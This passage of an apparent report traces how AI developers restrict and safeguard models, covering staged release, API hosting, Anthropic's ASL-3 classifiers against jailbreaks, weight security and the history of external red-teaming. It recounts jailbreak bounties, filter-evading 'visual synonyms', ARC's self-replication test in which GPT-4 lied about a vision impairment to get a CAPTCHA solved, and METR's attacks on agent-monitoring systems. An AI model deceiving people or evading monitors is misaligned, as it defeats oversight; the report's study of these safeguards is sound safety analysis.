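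The wait for Astra's full cybersecurity abilities was much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that these would go to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to give members of its defensive security programme access next, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

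A release that reaches millions of subscribers a few days after the first organisations is hardly staged in the 2019 sense. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. The restriction on Astra's cyber abilities is much closer to the 2019 practice.

### What the frameworks changed

The two companies gave different reasons for restricting access. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It based the decision on the cyber abilities its testers had found in the model. Under the RSP, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that the danger of a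 catastrophe from these remained low. The RSP required Anthropic to discuss publicly how the model changed the company's view of the risks, but not to limit who could use the model.

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra's Critical rating under its framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), it attributed its strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions to that rating. The order of customers is less clearly connected to the rating, and OpenAI appears to have used its own judgement to choose which customers would get access first.

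The practice of restricted release has changed little. Before the first scaling policies, the GPT-2 team had wanted to give others time to adapt, and OpenAI had limited DALL-E 2 to a small group of users. Project Glasswing also limits access to give others time to adapt, but on a far larger scale. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

Developers have also kept the power to decide who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Neither company handed the choice to such a body in 2026. The US government did intervene with an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But by late August Anthropic was widening access to Mythos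 5 for defenders, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is therefore a continuation of its earlier practice, since it held back Claude on its own judgement in 2022 and says its RSP played no part in the Mythos Preview decision. The one-day review before internal use is an addition, because no equivalent from before the 2023 policies is publicly known, though Anthropic does not attribute it to an RSP rule either. OpenAI's handling of Astra is an extension of its practice with GPT-2 in 2019, when no finding about the model would have obliged it to act. With Astra, a threshold written in advance triggered safeguards that had to be in place before release.

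Outsiders can check less than they could in 2019. Anyone with suitable hardware could download each version of GPT-2 and repeat OpenAI's tests on it. Mythos Preview and Astra run only on servers the developers control or approve, so independent researchers can test them only if they are given access. Anthropic gave external testers, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview and promised a public report on Project Glasswing within 90 days.

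## API access and the safeguards around hosted models

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its best language model and, from June 2020, offered GPT-3 only through an API. Anthropic and OpenAI offered Mythos Preview and Astra in much the same way six years later. Most safeguards on how people use a model depend on the developer withholding the weights and providing access through an API.

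### What keeping the weights allows

*Structured Access*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022), named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the weights gives people both, while one that hosts the model keeps the file and lets people use the tool within limits the developer sets.

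Releasing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then couldn't generate any text, while others found replacement code online and had the whole system. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information enables only beneficial uses. He sees the same problem in the staged release of GPT-2, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

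Hosting allows much finer control. The developer can filter requests and answers, keep records by account to help it notice a customer who is sending spam, and switch off a single dangerous capability for everyone. Some controls don't require software. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can turn away customers who plan to do that, instead of removing medicine from the training data.

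These controls would do little if users could remove them, as anyone with the model's weights can by retraining it. API customers do not have the weights, but they could still collect the model's answers and train a copy on them. This is one reason developers limit the number of requests per account.

One objection to hosting is that it gives the developer a great deal of power over who may do what with a model, when the developer also has a product to sell. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and he suggests a shared hosting service whose experts would decide on behalf of many developers. He also argues that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. These are good arguments against the claim that hosting must concentrate power, but they help little with GPT-3, where OpenAI wrote the rules, enforced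 them and could change them.

### The GPT-3 API, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI opened its API as a private beta on 11 June 2020, so customers had to request access and wait (OpenAI, 2020). Far more customers requested access than it would admit. A separate programme for academics attracted tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI began with a very small group.

Developers who were given access had to pass a second review before launching an application to the public. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky it was, who the end users would be and how the developer planned to handle misuse. They looked especially at how open-ended the application was, because a service that turns any prompt into unlimited text is easy to abuse. According to Shevlane, OpenAI wanted to keep customers from building a general chatbot, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics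 questions would probably be approved. He also says OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts.

OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (campaigns that pretend to have popular support). It would also cut off applications with too few protections against misuse by their own users.

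VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* that by March 2021 customers had built more than 300 applications, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day, an average of at most 15 million per application. A review before launch can establish an application's purpose, but staff could not read all of its output afterwards, so OpenAI also needed automatic checks.

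OpenAI removed the waiting list for its API on 18 November 2021, saying that its progress on safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting at once, though OpenAI still reviewed apps before they went live. It offered developers a free content filter and was testing narrower filters with some customers. Its rules banned nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware.

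OpenAI wrote that it prohibited certain types of adult material altogether because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. It hoped to allow some of these types once the filters improved. The nine categories did not include help with biological or chemical weapons, the main concern of the later frameworks.

### What two years of customers taught OpenAI

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not expected. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malware, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

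OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda operations had employed people to write long articles. A pilot study with longer texts then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse where it had no clear policy, and that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

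This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, when it could only search public forums for people discussing misuse. With the API, it could see misuse directly and stop it. But the figure of "hundreds" covers only the people it caught. OpenAI itself asked what incidents it might be missing, and was only exploring whether to publish statistics.

Learning from customers also works much better for common harms than for rare ones. A company can tolerate some spam while it improves its spam detection, but it can't wait for a successful biological attack to learn which requests it should have blocked. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse therefore have to rely on forecasts, and OpenAI's first forecast of how people would misuse GPT-3 missed some of the most common abuses.

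The practices soon spread beyond one company, at least on paper. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models, issued joint principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The principles advised providers to publish usage rules and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. They also covered testing, documenting a model's weaknesses, consulting widely and treating data labelers with respect. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support.

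Those statements show that the leading developers knew and approved of the standard safeguards more than a year before the first framework. They are weaker evidence of what the developers did, since Anthropic had not yet released a model of its own. The principles also set no capability level at which a model would need stronger protection. Percy Liang of Stanford University praised the three companies for taking a first step but wanted more people to have a say, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

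### The commercial case for hosting

In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. Revenue would help pay for its research, including its safety work. The models were so large that few others could run them. OpenAI could also respond to misuse through the API, so it felt "inherently safer" to start small and widen access over time.

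The commercial and safety reasons therefore both favored hosting models, and such reasons also coincided in smaller choices. OpenAI noted that rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. Customers strongly preferred the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions as part of its alignment research. Because commercial and safety reasons coincided, a developer's decision to host a model is poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety. This overlap also explains why developers needed no safety framework to keep hosting models.

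In 2026, as in 2020, the developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, decides who may use the model and can withdraw access. The first RSP required Anthropic to red-team any release of an ASL-3 model's weights and any service that let customers retrain such a model. Anthropic thought that such a release might not be able to pass. The requirement would be a real change for a company that publishes its weights, but Anthropic was already keeping its own private.

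### ASL-2: existing practice under a new name

Anthropic stated that the ASL-2 measures were its existing practice, and its list of them supports this. The list consisted of model cards, an acceptable use policy, channels for reporting harmful output, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and automatic detection of misuse. On misuse detection, Anthropic stated that its website, API and distribution partners "currently use a classifier model" to identify harmful prompts and answers. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless.

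Anthropic also assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude. So the ASL-2 deployment rules continued existing practice under a new name, and they are the clearest example of this in the three founding frameworks. The policy did make these measures harder to drop, since the board now had to approve any change to it. The ASL-2 provisions on periodic testing for signs of ASL-3 capabilities and on protecting model weights were less settled. On weights, Anthropic partly repeated promises from July that it still had to carry out, such as a programme to detect insider threats.

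### How the ASL-3 classifiers work

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, the main new safeguard on the model's use was a set of classifiers that monitor both prompts and responses and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built its classifiers. Staff first wrote a "constitution" describing uses that were prohibited, clearly permissible, or possibly permissible but close to dangerous. Anthropic then generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind and used them to train language models to tell the three kinds apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 rules also concern chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

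The classifiers are not meant to block every relevant fact. Anthropic gives the example of the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, which anyone can look up. The system need not block it, though it often does. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would contribute to such weapons mostly by helping over a long period, through many exchanges. The classifiers therefore mainly target the "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole subject and so matters much more than a single bad answer.

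Anthropic doesn't assume that the classifiers will stop everything, so it runs a second set offline, after the conversation. These can be more powerful because no user is waiting for them, but they detect failures too late to prevent them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. It ran this bounty programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the launch, with the security company HackerOne, and then moved it to Opus 4. The bounty and other tests turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it has found remedies. Companies had already promised bounties of some kind in the White House commitments, but half of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues assessed scored zero on that promise.

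When somebody finds a new weakness, Anthropic aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks, depending on the threat. The 2023 RSP suggested a stricter deadline, such as half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur.

### Performance and cost

A classifier can let dangerous text through or block a legitimate question, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Better training data can reduce both. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tested this by training the system without the artificial harmless examples while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Robustness was more than 40% better with the artificial examples than without them, probably because a classifier needs good examples of what to allow before anyone can set a sensible cut-off for what to block. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced mistaken refusals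 by adding the topics that a previous version had blocked too often.

When Anthropic deployed the classifiers, it described the extra computing they required as "moderate" and said that false positives (legitimate exchanges blocked by mistake) had fallen significantly since the research stage. It expected the classifiers to affect a narrow range of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that generation with three newer designs:

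- separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, as in the earlier system;
- a single "exchange" classifier, which judges the prompt and the answer together;
- two exchange classifiers in sequence;
- a very cheap first check, called a linear probe, followed by a combination of a probe and an exchange classifier.

A linear probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, so it takes far less computing than running a second language model over the same text. A two-stage design can reserve the more demanding check for exchanges that look suspicious at the first stage. The researchers compared the designs on the number of serious weaknesses human attackers found per thousand queries, the hours they needed, the computing each design used, and how often it refused real users in its first week of service. The last design was the most robust and used the least computing, and the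 researchers judged its refusal rates acceptable.

This safeguard therefore seems to have become less burdensome and more effective. The evidence has limits, though. The tests come from the people who built the system, and human attackers with a fixed number of hours can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain. An average refusal rate also doesn't show who is refused. If most users never ask about biology, a virologist could still be refused regularly even when the overall rate is tiny.

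### From an optional filter to a required one

A filter for biological weapons has a clear precedent in Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Its 2023 classifier screened for harmful prompts and answers in general, and its acceptable use policy prohibited catastrophic uses. The filter would be an addition only on a narrow reading, because OpenAI's nine categories of 2021 did not include biological weapons.

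| Filter | What it looks for | Who has it switched on | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content filter, 2021 | Breaches of the content guidelines | Developers, who receive it free | None published with it |
| Anthropic's classifier, 2023 | Harmful prompts and answers | Users of Claude.ai, the API and partners' services, with rare exceptions | Detection and enforcement, with no stated level of robustness |
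| ASL-3 classifiers, 2025 | At first, content related to biological weapons | All users of a covered model except vetted ones | "Robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, together with the other ASL-3 measures |

Filtering existed before the frameworks, but Anthropic's framework extended it by making the model's capabilities the trigger and setting a standard that a company can fail to meet. The first RSP also applied automatic detection to Anthropic's own staff, with records of internal use kept for at least 30 days, whereas the controls OpenAI published in 2020 concerned customers.

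In 2023 Anthropic said that expert red-teaming of an ASL-3 model should cover at least extreme weapons risks and cybersecurity, but its ASL-3 deployment measures of 2025 covered only weapons.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A strong filter for biology will hinder people who make vaccines. The first RSP anticipated this and allowed for "tiered access", under which Anthropic could, for example, give a small group of vetted cancer researchers abilities that it withheld from everyone else.

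In 2025, Anthropic built a scheme for ASL-3 under which it can exempt organisations from certain classifier actions. The scheme applies to organisations that already have a relationship with the company. Before granting an exemption, Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy in the past. It then continues to monitor the organisation and can end the exemption if the organisation goes beyond what was agreed.

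In 2026 cybersecurity became the more prominent case of selective access. Trusted partners received Mythos 5, and OpenAI chose testers for Astra's full cyber abilities.

Vetting customers is an older practice. In 2020 OpenAI had to approve each user before they could use GPT-3 at all, and Shevlane mentions a Google service that could recognise the faces of certain celebrities and that Google offered only to some customers. The general-purpose developers later extended vetting to a new purpose. By 2025 nearly anyone could use Claude, and Anthropic vetted those who wanted to use it with part of the filter off. This is more useful to researchers than a blanket refusal. It also creates a new weakness, because a person who takes over a vetted organisation's account gets a model with fewer protections. This is presumably why Anthropic asks about an applicant's security as well as its intentions.

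### Protecting the weights

All of these controls depend on nobody stealing the weights. Under ASL-2, Anthropic promised to keep the weights in a secure environment, limit access to employees whose work required it, and set up a programme against insider threats. For ASL-3, it aimed to make criminals and other non-state groups unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states unable to do so "without significant expense".

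By May 2025 Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop sophisticated attackers outside government. Many were standard practice at careful organisations. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model weights, and computers could run only approved programs.

The limit on outbound data is more specific to AI. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, while the answers customers receive are short pieces of text, so a company can restrict how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights without disturbing its normal business much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

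This method can work even after an attacker has broken in. Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and expected to reach sufficiently low limits only over time. The company first had to learn how data moved out of its systems in general, which improved its ability to detect other problems. It still named sophisticated insiders as an area for further work.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. The low scores for weight security in the study by Wang and colleagues are based on three yes-or-no questions: whether a company describes its security practices for the weights, whether it has a programme against insider threats, and whether it limits access to the relevant staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got a yes on two, Amazon and Google on one, and the rest on none. The paper gives two different averages, and the correct one is 17%, or eight points out of a possible 48.

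The low average exaggerates the problem because some of the 16 companies mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues consider the commitment a bad fit for these companies. The result is still hard to excuse, because at least one company met each of the three criteria, so companies can evidently disclose that such a measure exists without revealing how it works.

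The ASL-2 requirement for weight security is a July 2023 promise under a new name. The ASL-3 requirement extends that promise by specifying the kind of attacker the security should stop and by tying the requirement to the model's capabilities. The limit on outbound data seems to be new, but confidence in this is low because developers disclosed so little about their earlier security that a similar limit could easily have gone unreported.

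There is also a limit to what a company can do alone. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions to be "currently not possible".

### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

None of this shows whether Anthropic would have built the same safeguards without a policy. The most detailed testimony on that question comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in a personal capacity on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP. He is far from neutral. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the new version. He therefore had reasons to argue both that the idea had worked and that the old text needed replacing.

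He believes that Anthropic would not have reached its current level of robustness to jailbreaks, for the particular uses its classifiers target, without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

Karnofsky gives even more weight to coordination. The company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap and fast, update them, deal with customers whose legitimate work they blocked, judge requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners who sold Claude ran the same protections. These jobs belonged to departments with other priorities and differing opinions about what was dangerous. The RSP gave the departments one stated goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, tracked the many decisions that could affect it. Karnofsky thinks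 that without this, only some teams would have cared and the resulting protections would have been weak.

This is plausible because it describes a mechanism, and because the commercial case for weapons classifiers is much weaker than the case for hosting. The classifiers use computing power and annoy some paying customers. Anthropic makes the same claim in its official announcement, but that is not independent support. Anthropic adds that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The RSP may have influenced those companies, or they might have built the classifiers anyway once their models became capable enough.

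Karnofsky calls the RSP's effect on security mixed. It led to a concerted effort, and he approves of the resulting increase in capacity for security work. He is less sure that so much of that capacity should have gone to protecting weights. He considers the limits on outbound data a fairly good bet, but worries that Anthropic may have neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer against all sorts of attacks.

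Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky regards as unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without the outbound limits. If he is right, those limits, the most distinctive ASL-3 security measure, may not have been needed to comply.

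Anthropic's work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had gone into ASL-3. People at the company generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the expected time without halting development or slowing it drastically. He concludes that a policy drives work best when its goals are ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky remains "pretty uncertain" whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort. He doesn't think helping novices make chemical or biological weapons is the gravest danger from AI, but he expects the skills Anthropic acquired to be useful against worse ones. Anthropic says only that it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost to its operations, not what else the same people could have done. Karnofsky asks whether very strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on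 many, and he doesn't claim to know.

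## External red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

Safeguards tied to a model's abilities, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, depend on how well testers look for those abilities. OpenAI was already testing for dangerous abilities in 2021, and it hired dozens of outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. The first scaling policies added few dangers to the list that developers test for, but had more effect on when developers run the tests.

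### From Codex to DALL-E 2

OpenAI introduced its programming model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The paper contains a hazard analysis, a structured search for factors that could lead a system to cause harm. OpenAI published the analysis partly "to encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in large machine-learning projects.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) gave a fuller account of the method a year later. OpenAI's researchers first measured what the model could do, then used the results to work out how one product, an API through which customers could ask Codex for code, could cause harm. They then picked out the most pressing risks. Safety frameworks put the steps in much the same order. The weak point in 2022 was that a human expert had to interpret and classify the model's output, so repeating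 the evaluation for every new version would have been slow.

OpenAI assessed GPT-3 and Codex itself. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes those assessments as groundwork and dates the company's use of outside testers from DALL-E 2. Scholars had also examined GPT-3 for bias, but only while businesses were already building on it. Vox asked Agarwal in 2021 whether that made sense, according to its article *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). She answered that OpenAI had so far let the two run in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

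Outside testers changed both DALL-E 2 and its release plan, although OpenAI had no published rule requiring it to act on their advice. In February 2022, before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only. OpenAI agreed and at first limited access to about 400 people, including some of its own staff and board members. The testers also found that "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch.

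The interest went beyond OpenAI. Anthropic published a study in 2022 of red-teaming as a way to reduce harmful output from language models.

### What GPT-4's testers found

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers the same month. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports more than 50 experts, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, alignment research, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare.

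Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of OpenAI's external testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. If those hours were typical of all 50 testers, the whole exercise took 500 to 2,000 hours, at most about one person's working year, which is not much time to cover a dozen subjects.

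The choice of testers also affected what they could find. OpenAI conceded that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruiting favoured the risks that academics and AI firms were already considering. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

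The testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, or wrong in ways that could delay an attacker, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI also pointed out that a weapon-maker needs more than information. Materials and laboratory equipment are often harder to get.

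Public accounts of GPT-4's chemistry testing do not quite agree. OpenAI wrote that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, with software that connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers. OpenAI may have meant the model working alone, or it may have meant more by "engineer" than White did by "suggest". The card does describe a tester who linked GPT-4 to chemistry tools and found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same steps might work for dangerous compounds. Even so, the card gives a milder impression than White's interview.

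The findings on cybersecurity were less alarming. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough for the model to take in at once, but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It could draft convincing phishing emails when given background on the target. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at attacks on military systems, told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to".

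### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model API, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

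ARC broke the problem into tasks, such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

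Overall, the model did badly at replicating itself, but ARC tested only early versions of GPT-4. The version OpenAI released could process more text at once and solved some problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that judging the released model reliably would require more experiments without these two restrictions. In its submission to the British government that October, OpenAI (2023) still called ARC's experiments preliminary. It reported the conclusion that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate itself, but did not repeat that more experiments were needed.

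METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023) covers both GPT-4 and Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic were using the same outside evaluator six months before the first RSP.

### The same dangers under new headings

In its October submission OpenAI also named the risks its planned Preparedness Framework would track. GPT-4's testers had been through all of them.

| What people tested in GPT-4 | Category planned in October 2023 | Tracked under version 2 (2025) |
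|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological threats | Biological and chemical capability |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws; phishing | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Copying itself and gathering resources | Autonomy | No category of its own |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Persuasion | Dropped |
| Nothing comparable | None | AI self-improvement |

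The last row is the exception. The GPT-4 card has a section headed "Acceleration", but it deals with races between companies and countries and reports no test of how well the model could do AI research. A capability evaluation for AI research is therefore an addition.

The White House commitments had spread some of these tests before OpenAI had a framework. The company checked whether DALL-E 3, its next image generator, could produce diagrams useful for making weapons, and said it did so within the scope of those commitments. The testers found minimal risk. MIT Technology Review asked the signatories for details for its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), and their answers showed more red-teaming than before. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the answers, could not tell whether the companies would have done the additional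 red-teaming without the commitments.

### From experts' impressions to repeatable tests

OpenAI also ran some repeatable tests on GPT-4, giving it fixed prompts meant to draw out hate speech or advice on self-harm or crime. Classifiers and human reviewers then measured how often the model complied. The company built these tests to compare versions of a model during training. They covered everyday harmful content, but the evidence on weapons and hacking came mostly from what experts noticed in their 10 to 40 hours of testing.

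Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), at ARC's evaluation team (later METR), began to close that gap for self-replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They replaced the improvised tasks of the GPT-4 test with a fixed set of twelve. *ARC Evals new report*, which announced their results, said it was highly unlikely that casual users of the GPT-4 and Claude versions tested could get near the danger level without access to fine-tuning. It also reported that better prompts and surrounding software made a significant difference, and that a developer's fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could considerably improve the relevant abilities. A low score therefore reflects both the model and the tools people had built for it at the time, and someone with better tools might get a higher score from the same model.

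OpenAI did something similar for biology in early 2024. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, and gave everyone the same kind of tasks. The study repeated the 2022 comparison between GPT-4 and search engines, this time with a control group. OpenAI hoped the test could serve as a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and more testing.

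Red-teaming now also supplies material for the repeatable tests. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt, the model's answer and a risk rating in a set format, so that its staff can turn good attacks into automated evaluations for later models.

Fixed tests can only find problems that someone thought to test for. Outside testers of the speech features of GPT-4o, released in 2024, noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, a problem for which probably no one had a benchmark. The testers for OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* came from an even wider range of fields than GPT-4's, including psychology, anthropology and child safety, and OpenAI presented their work as building on the earlier exercise. Open-ended probing has thus continued much as before, and repeatable tests extend it by applying a stricter standard of evidence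 to the same dangers. Part of that change dates from 2023 and came from ARC's team, which was also developing the idea of scaling policies, so it is hard to say whether the change in testing led to the policies or the reverse.

### When tests happen, and who acts on them

Before the frameworks, an approaching release triggered the known rounds of outside testing. The frameworks tied tests to growth in the model itself, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first RSP required tests after every fourfold increase and also every three months. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

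If a training run ended with 64 times the effective compute of the last model tested, Anthropic's rule would have called for three rounds of tests along the way, OpenAI's for six and Google DeepMind's for two. These differences suggest that nobody knew how quickly dangerous abilities arrive. But all three rules can trigger a test while a model is still in training and the company has no launch planned, and nothing on the public record from before September 2023 did that. In this case, the frameworks themselves clearly extended earlier practice on when to test.

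Outside testers had no power over deployment decisions before the scaling policies, and the policies did not give them any. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 testers by name and notes that taking part did not imply endorsement of OpenAI's deployment plans. OpenAI also hired forecasters to predict whether launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI developers. They expected a further six-month delay to reduce that risk, but OpenAI launched the model in March 2023. It had no obligation to wait, and the forecasters may have been wrong. Under the scaling policies, a company compares test results with a threshold it set in advance, but it still makes the comparison itself.

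### Governments and METR

Government testing of models was not part of safety practice before the first scaling policies. In 2023 leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to give the UK's new AI Safety Institute access to their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given it access by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

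Two months later, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with its American counterpart. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements promising the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Haven asked what would happen if the institute found a problem, since both agreements were voluntary. Government testing added to earlier safety practice, but governments deserve most of the credit because they set up the institutes and asked for access.

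Private evaluators have become more involved in the companies' safety work. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that went beyond measuring abilities to assess whether that model, or others soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR did a similar assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. In October 2025 and March 2026, it also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

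External testing has gone further since GPT-4. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses internally to monitor its AI agents and keep them secure, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Three full working weeks come to about 120 hours, at least three times as long as any of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the *Financial Times* had spent. The METR exercise also targeted internal defences, whereas GPT-4's testers attacked a model that customers would soon use. However, it involved only one person, covered only part of the systems and depended on Anthropic granting access.

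In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's models, having relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a tendency to go along with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks than on some other tests. A competitor has the skill to find such faults and little reason to hide them. But all the models were already public, so the tests could not have delayed their release.

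### Is there less time for testing?

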